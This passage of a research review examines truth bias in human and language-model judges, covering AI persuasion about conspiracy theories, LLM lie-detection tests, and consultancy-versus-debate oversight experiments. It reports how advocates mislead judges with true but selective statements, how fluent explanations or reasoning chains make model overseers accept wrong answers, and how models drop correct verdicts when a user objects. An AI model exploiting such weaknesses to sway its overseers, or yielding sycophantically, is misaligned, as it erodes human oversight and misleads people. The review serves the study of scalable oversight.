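| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.8 | −11.2 |

In the first two experiments, the model was about equally persuasive when arguing for and against a conspiracy theory. On average, people did not give noticeably more weight to the side with better evidence. In the first experiment, however, 16% of people moved 40 points or more when the model argued against the theory, compared with 8% when it argued for it. People also rated the model's arguments as stronger when it argued for the theory, and their trust in AI rose more.

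These results show how easily a lone advocate can shift an uncertain person, but they do not give a false acceptance rate. Beliefs shifted by 12 to 14 points on average, much less than if people had believed whatever the model said. The experiments also use conspiracy theories as their false claims, and some theories of this kind turn out to be true.

The instruction in the third experiment went to the model, not to the people judging it. It more than halved the persuasive effect of arguing for a conspiracy and left the effect of arguing against one about the same. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote the theory, it did not really do so, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. But the instruction also made the model less persuasive when it did try, so these cases explain only part of the drop.

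Accurate statements did not fully protect people from being misled. A second AI model rated the truth of individual claims, and in the third experiment those for the conspiracies scored 90 out of 100 and those against scored 91, yet people still came to believe the conspiracies more. Costello and colleagues attribute this to "paltering", or misleading with true statements, as in the earlier example of the expert who leaves out the page on the brakes.

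The researchers also tested a correction. People who had heard the case for a conspiracy read a notice that the AI might have misled them, then had a second conversation in which an AI rebutted the specific false claims made in the first. This lowered belief by 17.7 points in the first experiment, to nearly six points below its level before the first conversation, and by 14.6 points in the second experiment, again to below the starting level.

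This is encouraging, since it means the false beliefs were not stubborn. But the AI that made the correction was also a lone advocate, and people believed it too. The result would look much the same whether people weighed the new evidence carefully or followed whichever AI spoke last. Testing a false correction of a true argument would help distinguish these explanations. The researchers measured belief immediately afterwards, so it is unclear how long the correction lasted.

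### Separating credulity from persuasion and missing evidence

People may accept a false claim because they trust advocates in general, because they lack the evidence that would expose it, or because they heard an unusually good argument. These experiments provide reasonable evidence for the second and third explanations. When the story was hidden from judges, they often erred because they never saw the decisive passage, and Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted more false answers when only the model changed.

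The case for general credulity is weaker, because all the advocates made arguments. A cleaner test would include a condition in which the expert names an answer without giving reasons. Judges who know that the expert is wrong half the time and have no view of their own would learn nothing from the bare assertion, so agreeing more than half the time would be credulity in the strict sense. Any further agreement once the expert starts arguing could count as persuasion. Adding the missing passage would show how much the lack of evidence contributed.

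What judges know about the odds of deception also limits how far the results apply. Michael and colleagues' judges knew that deception was as likely as not, which should have removed any truth default before the session began. Their 40% false acceptance rate therefore comes from people who had reason to be suspicious, and the same people might accept more from an expert they had no reason to doubt. None of the human experiments described here used open consultancy, in which the advocate is usually right and trust is more reasonable.

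The samples are also too small to show whether most remedies work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in false acceptance from 40% to 30% at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 350 false claims with the new procedure and 350 without it. Michael and colleagues had about 48 false claims from human consultants, and Carro and colleagues had about 40 in their human consultancy.

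## Tests asking language models whether a statement is a lie

Researchers have also given language models the standard lie-detection test, in which the model reads a statement or watches a recording and judges whether the speaker is lying. Nobody argues a case and the model cannot ask questions, so the test measures how readily a model accepts statements as honest before any persuasion.

### The first comparison with people

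Markowitz and Hancock (2024), in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, collected nearly 1,000 verdicts from people and early chatbots on whether messages were honest. People judged 59% to 64% of the messages honest and were right 50% to 53% of the time. The chatbots judged 67% to 99% of the messages honest.

The wide range for models came from differences in the prompt. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025) lists the rates for each prompt. With a neutral question, the models recognised 99.75% of truths and caught 1% of lies. When the prompt raised the possibility of deception, they still caught only 4.5% of lies. When it gave the actual share of lies, they caught 45% of them but recognised only 78% of truths. The same information raised the share of lies that people caught only from 39% to 41%.

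The models' rates imply a discriminability (d′) of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 under all three prompts, while the criterion (c) rose from about −2.6 to −0.5. These values are imprecise because the first two prompts produced rates close to 100%. Still, the base-rate prompt seems to have made the models less likely to accept statements as true without making them much better at distinguishing lies from truthful statements.

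Markowitz and Hancock also found that GPT-4 did not suspect deception when nobody had asked about honesty. They interpret this as a truth default, and it resembles Clare's finding that people seldom list thoughts about honesty unprompted. But a model given another task will usually just do that task, so its failure to mention lying is weak evidence of any underlying state.

### Eight models and three prompts

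Barkett and colleagues repeated the test with eight newer models, though these are now old too. Each model judged 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, under three prompts, for 4,800 verdicts in all. In the first prompt, the researchers asked whether the writer was lying or telling the truth. In the second, they began by noting that the text might be deceptive or truthful, and in the third, they stated that half of the texts were deceptive.

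Four of the models were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in steps before answering. The table gives the share of reviews each model judged genuine, so a share above 50% is a truth bias.

| Model | Reasoning model | First prompt | Second prompt | Third prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Yes | 57.5% | 49.5% | 56.5% | 54.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 66.5% | 29.0% | 39.0% | 44.8% |
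| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 92.5% | 69.0% | 74.5% | 78.7% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | Yes | 94.0% | 95.0% | 76.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 94.5% | 93.0% | 85.0% | 90.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | No | 79.5% | 65.5% | 55.5% | 66.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | No | 60.0% | 53.5% | 52.5% | 55.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | No | 53.0% | 51.5% | 21.5% | 42.0% |

The paper's main conclusion is that reasoning models have less truth bias, averaging 59.3% against 71.0% for the others. Those averages cover only three pairs of models, each pair from one company, and leave out o4-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Across all eight models, reasoning models average 66.6% and the rest 63.7%. Even within the three pairs, DeepSeek's reasoning model had more truth bias than its non-reasoning counterpart. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't establish that reasoning reduces truth bias, and the full table gives little evidence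 that it does.

They also say that reasoning models remain more truth-biased than people. The averages support this with the neutral prompt (72% for the three paired reasoning models, 64% for Markowitz and Hancock's human judges) but not with the base-rate prompt (57% for the models, 59% for the human judges).

Small changes to the prompt's wording affected the models very differently. The share of reviews that Claude 3.7 Sonnet called genuine fell from two-thirds to less than a third. Jittham's later hotel-review test, in which the same model called 30.5% genuine, therefore reflects its behavior under only some prompts. GPT-4.1's answers hardly changed, and it still called 85% of the reviews genuine when told that only half were.

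### Why o3 scored higher than GPT-4.1

OpenAI's o3 was the most accurate model overall, and GPT-4.1 was one of the most credulous. Their results on genuine and fake reviews give a clearer picture of how they differ:

| Model | Prompt | Genuine reviews recognised | Fakes caught | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | First | 75% | 59% | 0.90 | −0.22 |
| o3 | Second | 74% | 75% | 1.32 | 0.02 |
| o3 | Third | 74% | 60% | 0.90 | −0.20 |
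| GPT-4.1 | First | 99% | 10% | 1.04 | −1.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | Second | 98% | 12% | 0.88 | −1.61 |
| GPT-4.1 | Third | 97% | 27% | 1.27 | −1.25 |

On average, the two models have almost the same d′. On these figures, GPT-4.1 could tell genuine reviews from fakes about as well as o3, but it accepted nearly everything. The estimate for GPT-4.1 is as fragile as it was in Jittham's test, because it depends on the one to three genuine reviews the model rejected.

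With the second prompt, o3 caught many more fake reviews and its accuracy on genuine ones barely fell, so it seemed better at telling the two apart. The improvement disappeared with the third prompt, even though that prompt also mentioned deception. Some of the improvement was probably luck, since there were only 100 fakes.

Barkett and colleagues describe high accuracy on truths combined with low accuracy on lies as sycophantic. Their experiment can't support this, because no prompt contained a user's opinion for the model to agree with. The reviewer was a stranger, and the user only wanted a verdict. Any judge that accepts most messages will show the veracity effect, whatever its reason for accepting them. The paper also includes GPT-3.5 Turbo among the models with this asymmetry, although that model recognised 22% of genuine reviews and caught 79% of fakes under the third prompt.

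Training models to please users may still have the side effect of making them endorse any text they read. A test for sycophancy would require a user who states an opinion, as in Jittham's experiment, where the user contradicted the model's verdict.

### Lie bias in interrogations

Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged far too many truthful statements to be lies in some settings. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports twelve studies in which the model judged recordings of people. The studies varied the topic, the length of the recording, the share of lies and the role the model played. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), a university news release, reports that in one study the model was right about 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths.

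Cohen's *Can AI detect when a person is lying* traces those two rates to short interrogations, in which the model caught most liars because it called nearly everyone a liar. The rates imply a d′ of about 0.2, close to that of people in lie-detection experiments, and a c of almost 1.

When people talked about their friends, the same model tended to believe them. It judged 71.7% of the statements honest and was right 57.7% of the time, its best result. In the preprint of *The (In)Efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments*, Markowitz and Levine say that the model had a "guilt bias" when people denied wrongdoing. An interrogation implies that somebody already suspects the speaker, which may be enough to make the model more likely to judge a statement a lie. But the settings also differed in topic and style, so the studies do not show that the accusation caused the difference.

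The model did worst on longer interviews, in which people can tell liars from honest speakers more than 70% of the time. Cohen reports that its accuracy there was 42.7%, falling to 15.9% when lies were as rare as in ordinary life. The Park–Levine formula offers a simpler explanation for this drop than Cohen's suggestion that dishonesty had become harder to spot. The model called most honest speakers liars, so its accuracy would fall sharply once most speakers were honest, even if its behaviour did not change.

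Accounts differ on whether the assigned role mattered. Cohen reports that asking the model to act as, for example, a federal investigator or a first-year student changed how trusting it was but not how accurate. In their own later summary, Markowitz and Levine write that these personas made no meaningful difference to trust or accuracy.

### Separating lies from false statements

A model's verdicts on hotel reviews or cheating don't show whether it is judging the speaker's honesty or just how believable the content is. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) describes DEFABEL, a collection of texts designed to separate the two. Participants wrote arguments in German or English for a statement they were given, and reported whether they believed it. An argument counted as deceptive if its writer did not believe the statement, even if the statement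 was true.

This resembles assigned consultancy more than a hotel review does, because the writer defends a position someone else chose. But the writers were not experts, and the model had to judge their sincerity rather than whether they were right.

Four fairly small models first judged the texts using a simple prompt that told them the writer's intention mattered more than factual accuracy. All four strongly tended to call the DEFABEL arguments honest. The researchers then tried eight more detailed prompts on three of the models, some with labelled examples and some with an instruction to reason step by step. The step-by-step instruction reversed the bias, and the models called too many texts deceptive. This effect was strongest in Mistral-7B, the smallest model.

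In larger models, GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama, the bias towards "honest" returned under every type of prompt, including step-by-step prompts. Neither size nor prompting made models much better at telling sincere arguments from insincere ones. The best DEFABEL results were mostly between 0.53 and 0.57 on F1, a measure of classification quality on which random guessing scores about 0.5. One prompt reached 0.73, but largely because the model called everything deceptive. Results were similar for German and English texts.

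The models did better on some other collections of texts, especially when the prompt included labelled examples similar to the text being judged. Velutharambath and colleagues suspect this success comes from quirks in how researchers collected the texts. In the hotel-review collection that Barkett and colleagues used, the honest reviews came from real customers, while researchers commissioned the fakes separately. A model could tell the two groups apart by style without detecting any general sign of dishonesty. A d′ near 1 on those reviews may therefore overstate how well the same model would judge an unfamiliar advocate.

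### Giving models a theory of deception

*Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) tested whether a model judges statements better when it has a scientific theory to follow. The study used seven theories and four models, including two from 2026 (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash). The models judged 700 statements from hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court testimony and two sets of interviews with students who denied cheating. Levine, whose truth-default theory was one of the seven, did not help build the system or analyse the results.

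The instructions always summarised the main principles of one theory. In half of the 39,200 judgements, the model also received six passages retrieved from publications about that theory. The passages lowered average truth bias only from 59.7% to 57.0%, and accuracy stayed at about 54.5%.

The choice of theory mattered far more. Models that had read a summary of truth-default theory, which holds that most communication is honest, judged 88.1% of statements honest. Those that had read about the verifiability approach judged 32.2% honest. This approach holds that honest people give details others could check and that liars avoid them, so a model following it might judge any statement with few such details dishonest.

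Accuracy is a poor measure of which theory helped. Truth-default theory ranked second of the seven, at 57.9%, but 59.4% of the statements were honest, so a judge who believed every statement would have been more accurate than the models were with any of the theories. Averaged over all seven, the models called 58.3% of the statements honest, close to the actual share. By Levine's definition, they had no overall truth bias, though individual theories produced large biases in both directions.

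Comparing two theories on each kind of material separates the criterion from discernment. The table uses the runs without retrieved passages. For the cheating interviews, it covers the set with only the students' side of the conversation.

| Material | Judged honest, truth-default theory | Judged honest, verifiability approach | d′, truth-default theory | d′, verifiability approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
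| Hotel reviews | 98.1% | 57.1% | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Court testimony | 80.6% | 29.8% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Opinions about friends | 91.1% | 17.6% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Cheating interviews | 84.4% | 24.3% | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Switching theories changed the share of statements judged honest by 41 to 74 percentage points but left d′ almost the same. Markowitz and Levine (2026) conclude that a theory gave the models a decision rule and no extra information about the message, and these figures support them. Discernment depended mostly on the material. (The cheating interviews included only 18 liars, and the first d′ for hotel reviews depends on a single rejected genuine review, so neither is precise.)

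The study shows how far apart instructions can push a model's verdicts. It had no condition in which the models judged without any theory, so it doesn't show what their verdicts would have been without instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate and the most truth-biased of the four models. Part of its advantage in accuracy could come from the mix of statements, since leaning towards belief helps a little when most statements are true.

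### A criterion that moves

These tests suggest that language models do not have one fixed truth bias. The same model can be credulous about friends and suspicious of people under interrogation. Rewording a question moved Claude 3.7 Sonnet's truth bias by 37.5 points on identical reviews. In signal-detection terms, the criterion depends heavily on the prompt and the material, and it often shifts without improving discernment.

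The share of reviews judged genuine also depended on the model. Under Barkett and colleagues' neutral prompt, it ranged from 53% to 94.5%, although every model saw the same texts. GPT-4.1 judged at least 85% of reviews genuine under every prompt, so some models are much harder to shift than others. Differences in training presumably explain this variation, but developers' training methods differ in too many ways to tell from this comparison which difference is responsible.

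Developers who want to use a model as an overseer therefore can't rely on a published truth-bias figure for that model or for language models in general. They would have to measure how often the model accepts true claims and how often it accepts false ones, using the prompt and the kind of material it will be given as an overseer, and repeat the measurement if either changes.

### Possible causes of truth bias

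Barkett and colleagues report that Markowitz and Hancock attributed models' tendency to believe statements to their training text. People mostly write as if they believe one another, and a model that learns to imitate human text could learn to do the same. None of these experiments varied the training text, so none tests this explanation. The explanation is incomplete, because models trained on large amounts of human writing ended up with very different biases. It could still account for a general tendency towards belief that later training and prompts strengthen or weaken.

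Velutharambath and colleagues offer another explanation, that models trained to follow instructions and be agreeable are badly suited to questioning a writer's motives. Testing this would require comparing the same model before and after that training, with the same texts and prompts, which they did not do. The reversal they found under step-by-step prompts also complicates the explanation, since those models had the same training whether they were too suspicious or too trusting.

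There is more evidence for their second explanation, that models judge whether a statement is plausible instead of whether its writer is sincere. They sorted the reasons that Mistral-7B gave for its mistakes. When it wrongly called a text honest, it often cited factual accuracy, a sincere tone or an expression of personal belief. When it wrongly called a text deceptive, its most common reason was that the text misrepresented facts or science.

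Some of Mistral-7B's answers suggest that it was not checking facts. Four participants wrote about camels, two arguing that the humps store water and two that they store fat. One writer on each side did not believe what they wrote. Mistral-7B labeled all four honest and described both the water claim and the fat claim as accurate. It seems that a text only had to be confident and coherent to be judged honest. If stronger models behave the same way, a fluent advocate would have an advantage whether its answer was right or wrong.

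However, the stated reasons are limited evidence, because the prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the model may have been justifying a decision it had reached on other grounds. The analysis also covered only one small model's reasons. DEFABEL separates belief from fact, and a better test would use that separation to compare how often models accept sincere arguments for false statements with how often they accept insincere arguments for true ones. Models should accept more of the sincere arguments if they judge sincerity, and more of the insincere ones if they judge factual plausibility.

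## Experiments in which language models judge a lone advocate

Kenton and colleagues ran the first broad test of how model judges respond to an advocate's argument, which is absent from tasks such as sorting genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. They used 128 two-answer questions from each of nine sets. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the advocate, called the consultant. The judges were the same model and three weaker ones: Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and the small Gemma 7B. Developers have long since replaced all four.

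In three of the sets, only the consultant could read the text the questions were about, though software checked its quotations for the judge. In five sets, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, both models had the same information, so the consultant's only advantage was greater ability. The last set used images that both models could see. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could process images, so on this set it judged another copy of itself.

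When the researchers assigned the answers, judges were more accurate in debates than in consultancies on all nine tasks. On the image questions, judges that heard a consultant were less accurate than judges that answered alone. Cutting the consultancy from three rounds to one made no significant difference, so the judges' follow-up questions seem to have achieved little.

### When the advocate argues for its own answer

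Kenton and colleagues drew their open consultancy results from conversations they had already run. They asked the consultant model each question directly, then kept only the consultancies in which its assigned answer matched the one it had given. The answers it chose were right on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of question. Judges were about equally convinced by right and wrong choices, which implies a d′ near zero for these claims.

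Judges did better in the assigned version. They accepted right answers about as often in both versions, but they accepted more of the wrong answers that the consultant would have chosen itself. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is because a strong model mostly makes mistakes on hard questions, whereas an experimenter assigns wrong answers to easy and hard questions alike. If so, an advocate's own mistakes are harder to catch than assigned ones, and assigned consultancy will underestimate how often judges accept false claims in ordinary use.

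The evidence for this is fairly limited. The consultant chose wrongly on only about 46 hidden-text questions, 102 questions without a text and 37 image questions. It was also still instructed to defend an assigned answer. A consultant told that it could choose might have expressed some doubt.

In open debate, one debater defends the answer the model would choose and another argues for the alternative. Judges accepted wrong choices much less often than in open consultancy, but they also accepted right choices somewhat less often. The more often the model chooses correctly, the more this second drop lowers accuracy. If the model is right 88% of the time, then to keep accuracy the same, debate must cut acceptance of wrong choices by 7.3 percentage points for every point it cuts acceptance of right ones. The required cut falls to 2.4 points if the model is right 71% of the time.

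Open debate was less accurate than open consultancy on the hidden-text questions. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well in both, and the weaker judges did worse in debate. An overseer who only wants the most accurate verdicts today might therefore prefer the lone advocate, but a developer who uses the verdicts for training has a reason to prefer debate. A judge that accepts right and wrong answers equally often gives the advocate no reward for being right.

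### The dispute over the baseline

Kenton and colleagues concede that assigned consultancy is a weak baseline for debate, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that it would be surprising if debate did not outperform assigned consultancy, since a judge in a debate always hears the case for the truth.

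They don't think open consultancy solves the problem, because a judge that believes everything the advocate says scores well in it but provides no oversight. Its score would fall sharply if a future advocate preferred to deceive.

Their alternative is to measure how much better an advocate does by telling the truth, which they call the agent score difference:

ASD = log(p₁) − log(p₂)

Here p₁ is the probability that the judge gives to the true answer after an advocate argues for it, and p₂ is the probability that it gives to the false answer after an advocate argues for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is 0.29. A judge scores 0 if it believes every advocate, however honest the advocates are.

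When judges only accept or reject an answer, this measure ranks assigned consultancy and debate in the same order as accuracy does. If an advocate earns one point whenever the judge accepts its answer, it gains H − F by arguing for the truth, where H and F are the acceptance rates for true and false claims. Accuracy in an assigned consultancy is 0.5 + (H − F)/2, and the same relation holds in a debate. The choice of measure matters more when judges report probabilities, and most in open consultancy, where accuracy mostly reflects how often the advocate is right.

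Neither measure removes the objection that a debate judge always hears the true side. This is not a flaw if the overseer only wants to know whether to add a second advocate, but it remains unclear whether debate helps because the advocates rebut each other or only because the judge sees more arguments.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried their measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. A perfect judge would get 2 on the version of the score they used. The judge scored 1.24 with no help, 1.23 after reading a single argument, and between 1.37 and 1.42 in debates. In consultancies, where it could question the advocate, it scored 0.28 to 0.37. Sudhir and colleagues conclude that talking with the advocate made the judge easier to manipulate.

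That would fit the finding that people who talk with a speaker become more trusting but not more accurate. However, only the consultants were told that their arguments did not need to be correct and that their sole goal was to convince the judge. These instructions may have made them more ruthless, which could explain some of the gap, especially since Kenton and colleagues found no significant effect of extra rounds.

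### Fixed answers and varied explanations

A consultant gives the judge evidence, rhetoric and conversation together. Cai and colleagues isolated the effect of an explanation with a benchmark called JUPE. Its main set has 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models report things that are not there. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini gave one answer to each question, and 84 were right and 96 wrong.

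Fourteen models then judged these answers. Each judge saw the image, the question and the answer, but not the correct solution, and chose one of four verdicts from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The researchers counted the two lower verdicts as rejections. They kept the answers the same and changed only the accompanying text:

- a plain explanation that GPT-5.4 mini wrote to justify the answer
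- the step-by-step reasoning that it had produced along with the answer
- a persuasive rewriting of that reasoning, using one of 41 techniques
- an empty explanation, made of generic phrases about careful examination
- a mismatched explanation, taken from a different question in the same field

The table gives averages over the 14 judges. The last two columns show the change from the condition with no explanation, and a negative change in c is a shift towards acceptance.

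| Text with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Change in c | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | – | – |
| Plain explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Persuasive rewriting | 29.9% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Empty explanation | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Mismatched explanation | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

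None of the changes in d′ is distinguishable from zero. The explanations made the judges more willing to accept right and wrong answers by similar amounts, so accuracy hardly changed. If the judges had found explanations of right answers noticeably better than explanations of wrong ones, d′ should have risen.

The shift affected confident verdicts too. When a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", adding a plausible explanation led it to accept the same answer 36% to 39% of the time. The empty explanation did this 10% of the time, so random variation between runs doesn't explain most of these reversals.

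Persuasive explanations led judges to accept more wrong answers even on questions they could usually answer themselves. The researchers selected 70 easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time on their own, and paired them with deliberately wrong answers. Adding persuasive explanations lowered the average rejection rate from 84% to 77%. The drop was smaller than on the main set, so knowing the answer probably gives some protection. Because this set had no right answers to judge, the results cannot separate a change in the judges' criterion for accepting answers from a change in their discernment.

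The judges did use the images. When the researchers replaced the images with blanks for 11 of the judges, d′ fell in 40 of 44 comparisons. The judges apparently weighed the text against the images but gave the text too much weight.

### Support for the particular answer

The effect of an explanation on acceptance seems to depend on whether it supports the particular answer. The empty explanation slightly lowered acceptance, and the mismatched one lowered it a great deal, for right answers as well as wrong ones. Both should have raised acceptance if any text of the right length and tone made an answer more acceptable.

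The judges' task was to decide whether the answer matched the image, but when the explanation concerned a different picture, they rejected more than half of the right answers. Rejecting such responses is not unreasonable, since something has clearly gone wrong. But the judges seem to have used the fit between answer and explanation as a sign of correctness, and a competent advocate can supply that fit for almost any answer.

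Two of the 14 judges did not become more willing to accept answers when given an explanation. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers when they came with no explanation and 67.7% when they came with a plain one. Its criterion moved about 0.12 towards rejection with every kind of supporting explanation and with the empty one, so the explanation's content hardly mattered. It also reacted least to the mismatched explanations.

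With plain explanations, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers (38.5%, up from 28.1%) and fewer right ones (16.7%, down from 22.6%), and its d′ rose by 0.50. Its d′ also rose by 0.29 with the empty text, which contained no evidence, and the sampling error on each d′ is about 0.2, so the larger rise with explanations may not mean that Luna used their content. On a separate set of questions about locating objects in images, explanations made Luna more likely to accept wrong answers.

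Gemini 3.1 Pro's resistance may be partly due to extra reasoning. The researchers set every judge to the lowest level of reasoning its developer offered, which was "low" for Gemini 3.1 Pro, "minimal" for the other Gemini models and "none" for the GPT models. However, explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers when the researchers asked judges to reason before giving a verdict.

### Persuasive wording

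The persuasive rewritings in JUPE worked no better than the plain explanations. Other models rated how much rhetoric each of the 41 techniques added, and these ratings did not correlate with how many wrong answers the judges stopped rejecting.

Rhetoric can have a small effect when added to an argument that already includes its reasoning. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant phrases, such as flattery or an appeal to authority, to faulty solutions to mathematics problems. Fourteen models, now old, graded the solutions from 0 to 5. The largest reported increase was 8%, from 3.88 to 4.19 on one set of problems. In the cases where the most effective technique raised scores, it raised them by 3.55% on average, or little more than a tenth of a point.

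The scores before any persuasion are more worrying. GPT-3.5 gave these faulty solutions 3.9 to 4.4 points out of 5, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B gave them 3.0 to 3.7. Some of those points may be fair credit for partly correct work. Hwang and colleagues tested only faulty solutions, so it is unclear whether the added phrases would have raised the scores of correct solutions as much.

### Long reasoning and the loss of discernment

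*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested whether seeing the reasoning that a model wrote before answering helps a judge. The judge saw a question and a short answer, with or without the reasoning, and had to say "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise.

The paper reports mistakes as shares of all answers. The acceptance rates below, for 500 factual questions, instead use the number of right or wrong answers as the denominator. Each cell gives the rate without the reasoning first, then the rate with it.

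| Judge | Model that answered | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 84% → 96% | 50% → 86% | 1.0 → 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B | 89% → 83% | 30% → 29% | 1.7 → 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-8B | 91% → 56% | 29% → 8% | 1.9 → 1.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 74% → 98% | 23% → 91% | 1.4 → 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94% → 97% | 17% → 87% | 2.5 → 0.7 |
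| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 92% → 78% | 12% → 63% | 2.6 → 0.4 |

Tu and colleagues conclude that reasoning sways weak judges, while strong judges can partly use it as evidence. Their main support is that strong judges often became more accurate when they saw the small Qwen model's reasoning. For example, Claude's accuracy rose from 76% to 84%. But 77% of Qwen's answers were wrong, so almost any judge that rejected more of them would have become more accurate. On these questions, the reasoning made Claude more suspicious, and it rejected nearly half of the right answers. Its d′, which measures how well it told right answers from wrong ones, fell slightly.

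GPT-4o accepted 17% of DeepSeek's wrong answers when it saw only the answers and 87% when it also saw the reasoning. Seeing the reasoning made GPT-4o more willing to accept answers, and it also lost most of its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Its d′, which measures that ability, fell from 2.5 to 0.7.

JUPE found no such loss, possibly because its judges had little discernment to begin with. Their average rates without an explanation imply a d′ of only about 0.5. By contrast, GPT-4o and Claude could often recognise DeepSeek's wrong answers from their own knowledge, and a fluent explanation seems to have overridden that knowledge. The instruction to say "certain" only when sure complicates the comparison, because a judge with mild doubts counts as rejecting the answer.

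GPT-4o was harder to mislead on mathematics. On a balanced set of 140 competition problems, again with answers from Qwen3-8B, seeing the reasoning raised its acceptance of wrong answers only from about 1% to 9%. The weaker Qwen3-14B's acceptance rose from 34% to 87%. A capable judge can check mathematical steps for itself, but it can't confirm a date from the reasoning offered for it.

Tu and colleagues also inserted true but irrelevant sentences into the reasoning. Nearly all the judges then accepted fewer answers, especially when the sentences came at the start. As with JUPE's mismatched explanations, a break in coherence made the judges less credulous, even though it didn't affect whether the answer was right.

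### One advocate or two in legal cases

Legal disputes are a useful contrast because judges are supposed to be open to argument. For *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) selected 15 appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales in which the human judges had disagreed. Four models of differing skill wrote arguments for each side. Models in 20 configurations then read one argument from each side and decided the cases.

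Each advocate appeared at random on either side, so a judge that relied only on the merits should have let each advocate win about half the time, but none did. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the favoured one won between 58% and about 70% of cases, depending on the judge. In each judge's most lopsided pairing, the range was 63% to just over 90%.

An advocate's skill therefore still affects the judge when there is a second advocate. If the weaker advocate is arguing for the correct side, a persuadable judge may decide wrongly. But these cases have no agreed right answer, so the win rates don't measure false acceptance. Some of the successful advocates may also have won by finding a better legal point, which should influence a judge.

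Suttle and Lillis ran parallel trials in which a single advocate tried to persuade the judge, and found that judges were persuadable in a different way. The comparison also exposed a weakness in their measure. A judge can appear hard to persuade because it has firm views, or because it cannot tell strong arguments from weak ones and decides on something irrelevant, such as which argument came first. Their additional trials suggest that the second explanation applies to at least some of the models. Resisting a single persuasive advocate therefore doesn't show that a model is a good judge.

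### Yielding to a user

Jittham's hotel-review experiment tested whether models would abandon a verdict they had already stated when the user contradicted it without giving any reason. The six models changed between 15.5% and 34% of their verdicts after the contradiction, and 4% to 11% when the user only asked whether they were sure. JUPE instead measured how a model forms a view when given an argument, and nobody told the judge which verdict they wanted.

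All six models called more reviews genuine after the user objected, including the five that had started above half. Because the user objected to "genuine" and "fake" verdicts alike, a model that yielded equally often to both kinds of objection would have moved towards calling half the reviews genuine. The models seem to have yielded more readily when the user vouched for a review, which suggests that truth bias and sycophancy combined.

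The size of the effect is uncertain because Jittham's figures are inconsistent. On average, the models reportedly abandoned a correct verdict in 19.4% of trials and corrected a wrong one in 6.1%. That should have lowered accuracy by about 13 percentage points, but the reported drop is 6.3 points.

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, made a more direct comparison. They had eight models answer multiple-choice questions, then presented another model's argument for a different answer, either as a user's follow-up or side by side with the original answer for the model to compare. The original answer was right in about half of the cases.

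The models endorsed the same opposing argument more often when it came from a user in conversation. They also deferred to the user more often when the user gave detailed reasoning, even when that reasoning led to a wrong conclusion. Casual remarks with little or no justification swayed them more than formally worded critiques did. A consultant who answers the judge's questions in conversation may therefore benefit both from a plausible argument and from the judge's tendency to agree with whoever it is talking to.

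Both experiments used a single challenge, so they do not show whether a model that holds firm once would give way to a user who kept insisting. An overseer would look for errors in different places depending on which of the two tendencies a judge has. A judge that yields to pressure may do well if the advocate never replies, but that does not protect a judge that can be misled by the first explanation.

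### Comparison with human judges

Some of these effects also appear in people. In Wen and colleagues' study, human evaluators became less discerning when training had made a model's arguments more plausible. GPT-4o and Claude likewise became less discerning when they saw DeepSeek's reasoning. Human judges, like the model judges in Kenton and colleagues' study, were more accurate in debates than in assigned consultancies.

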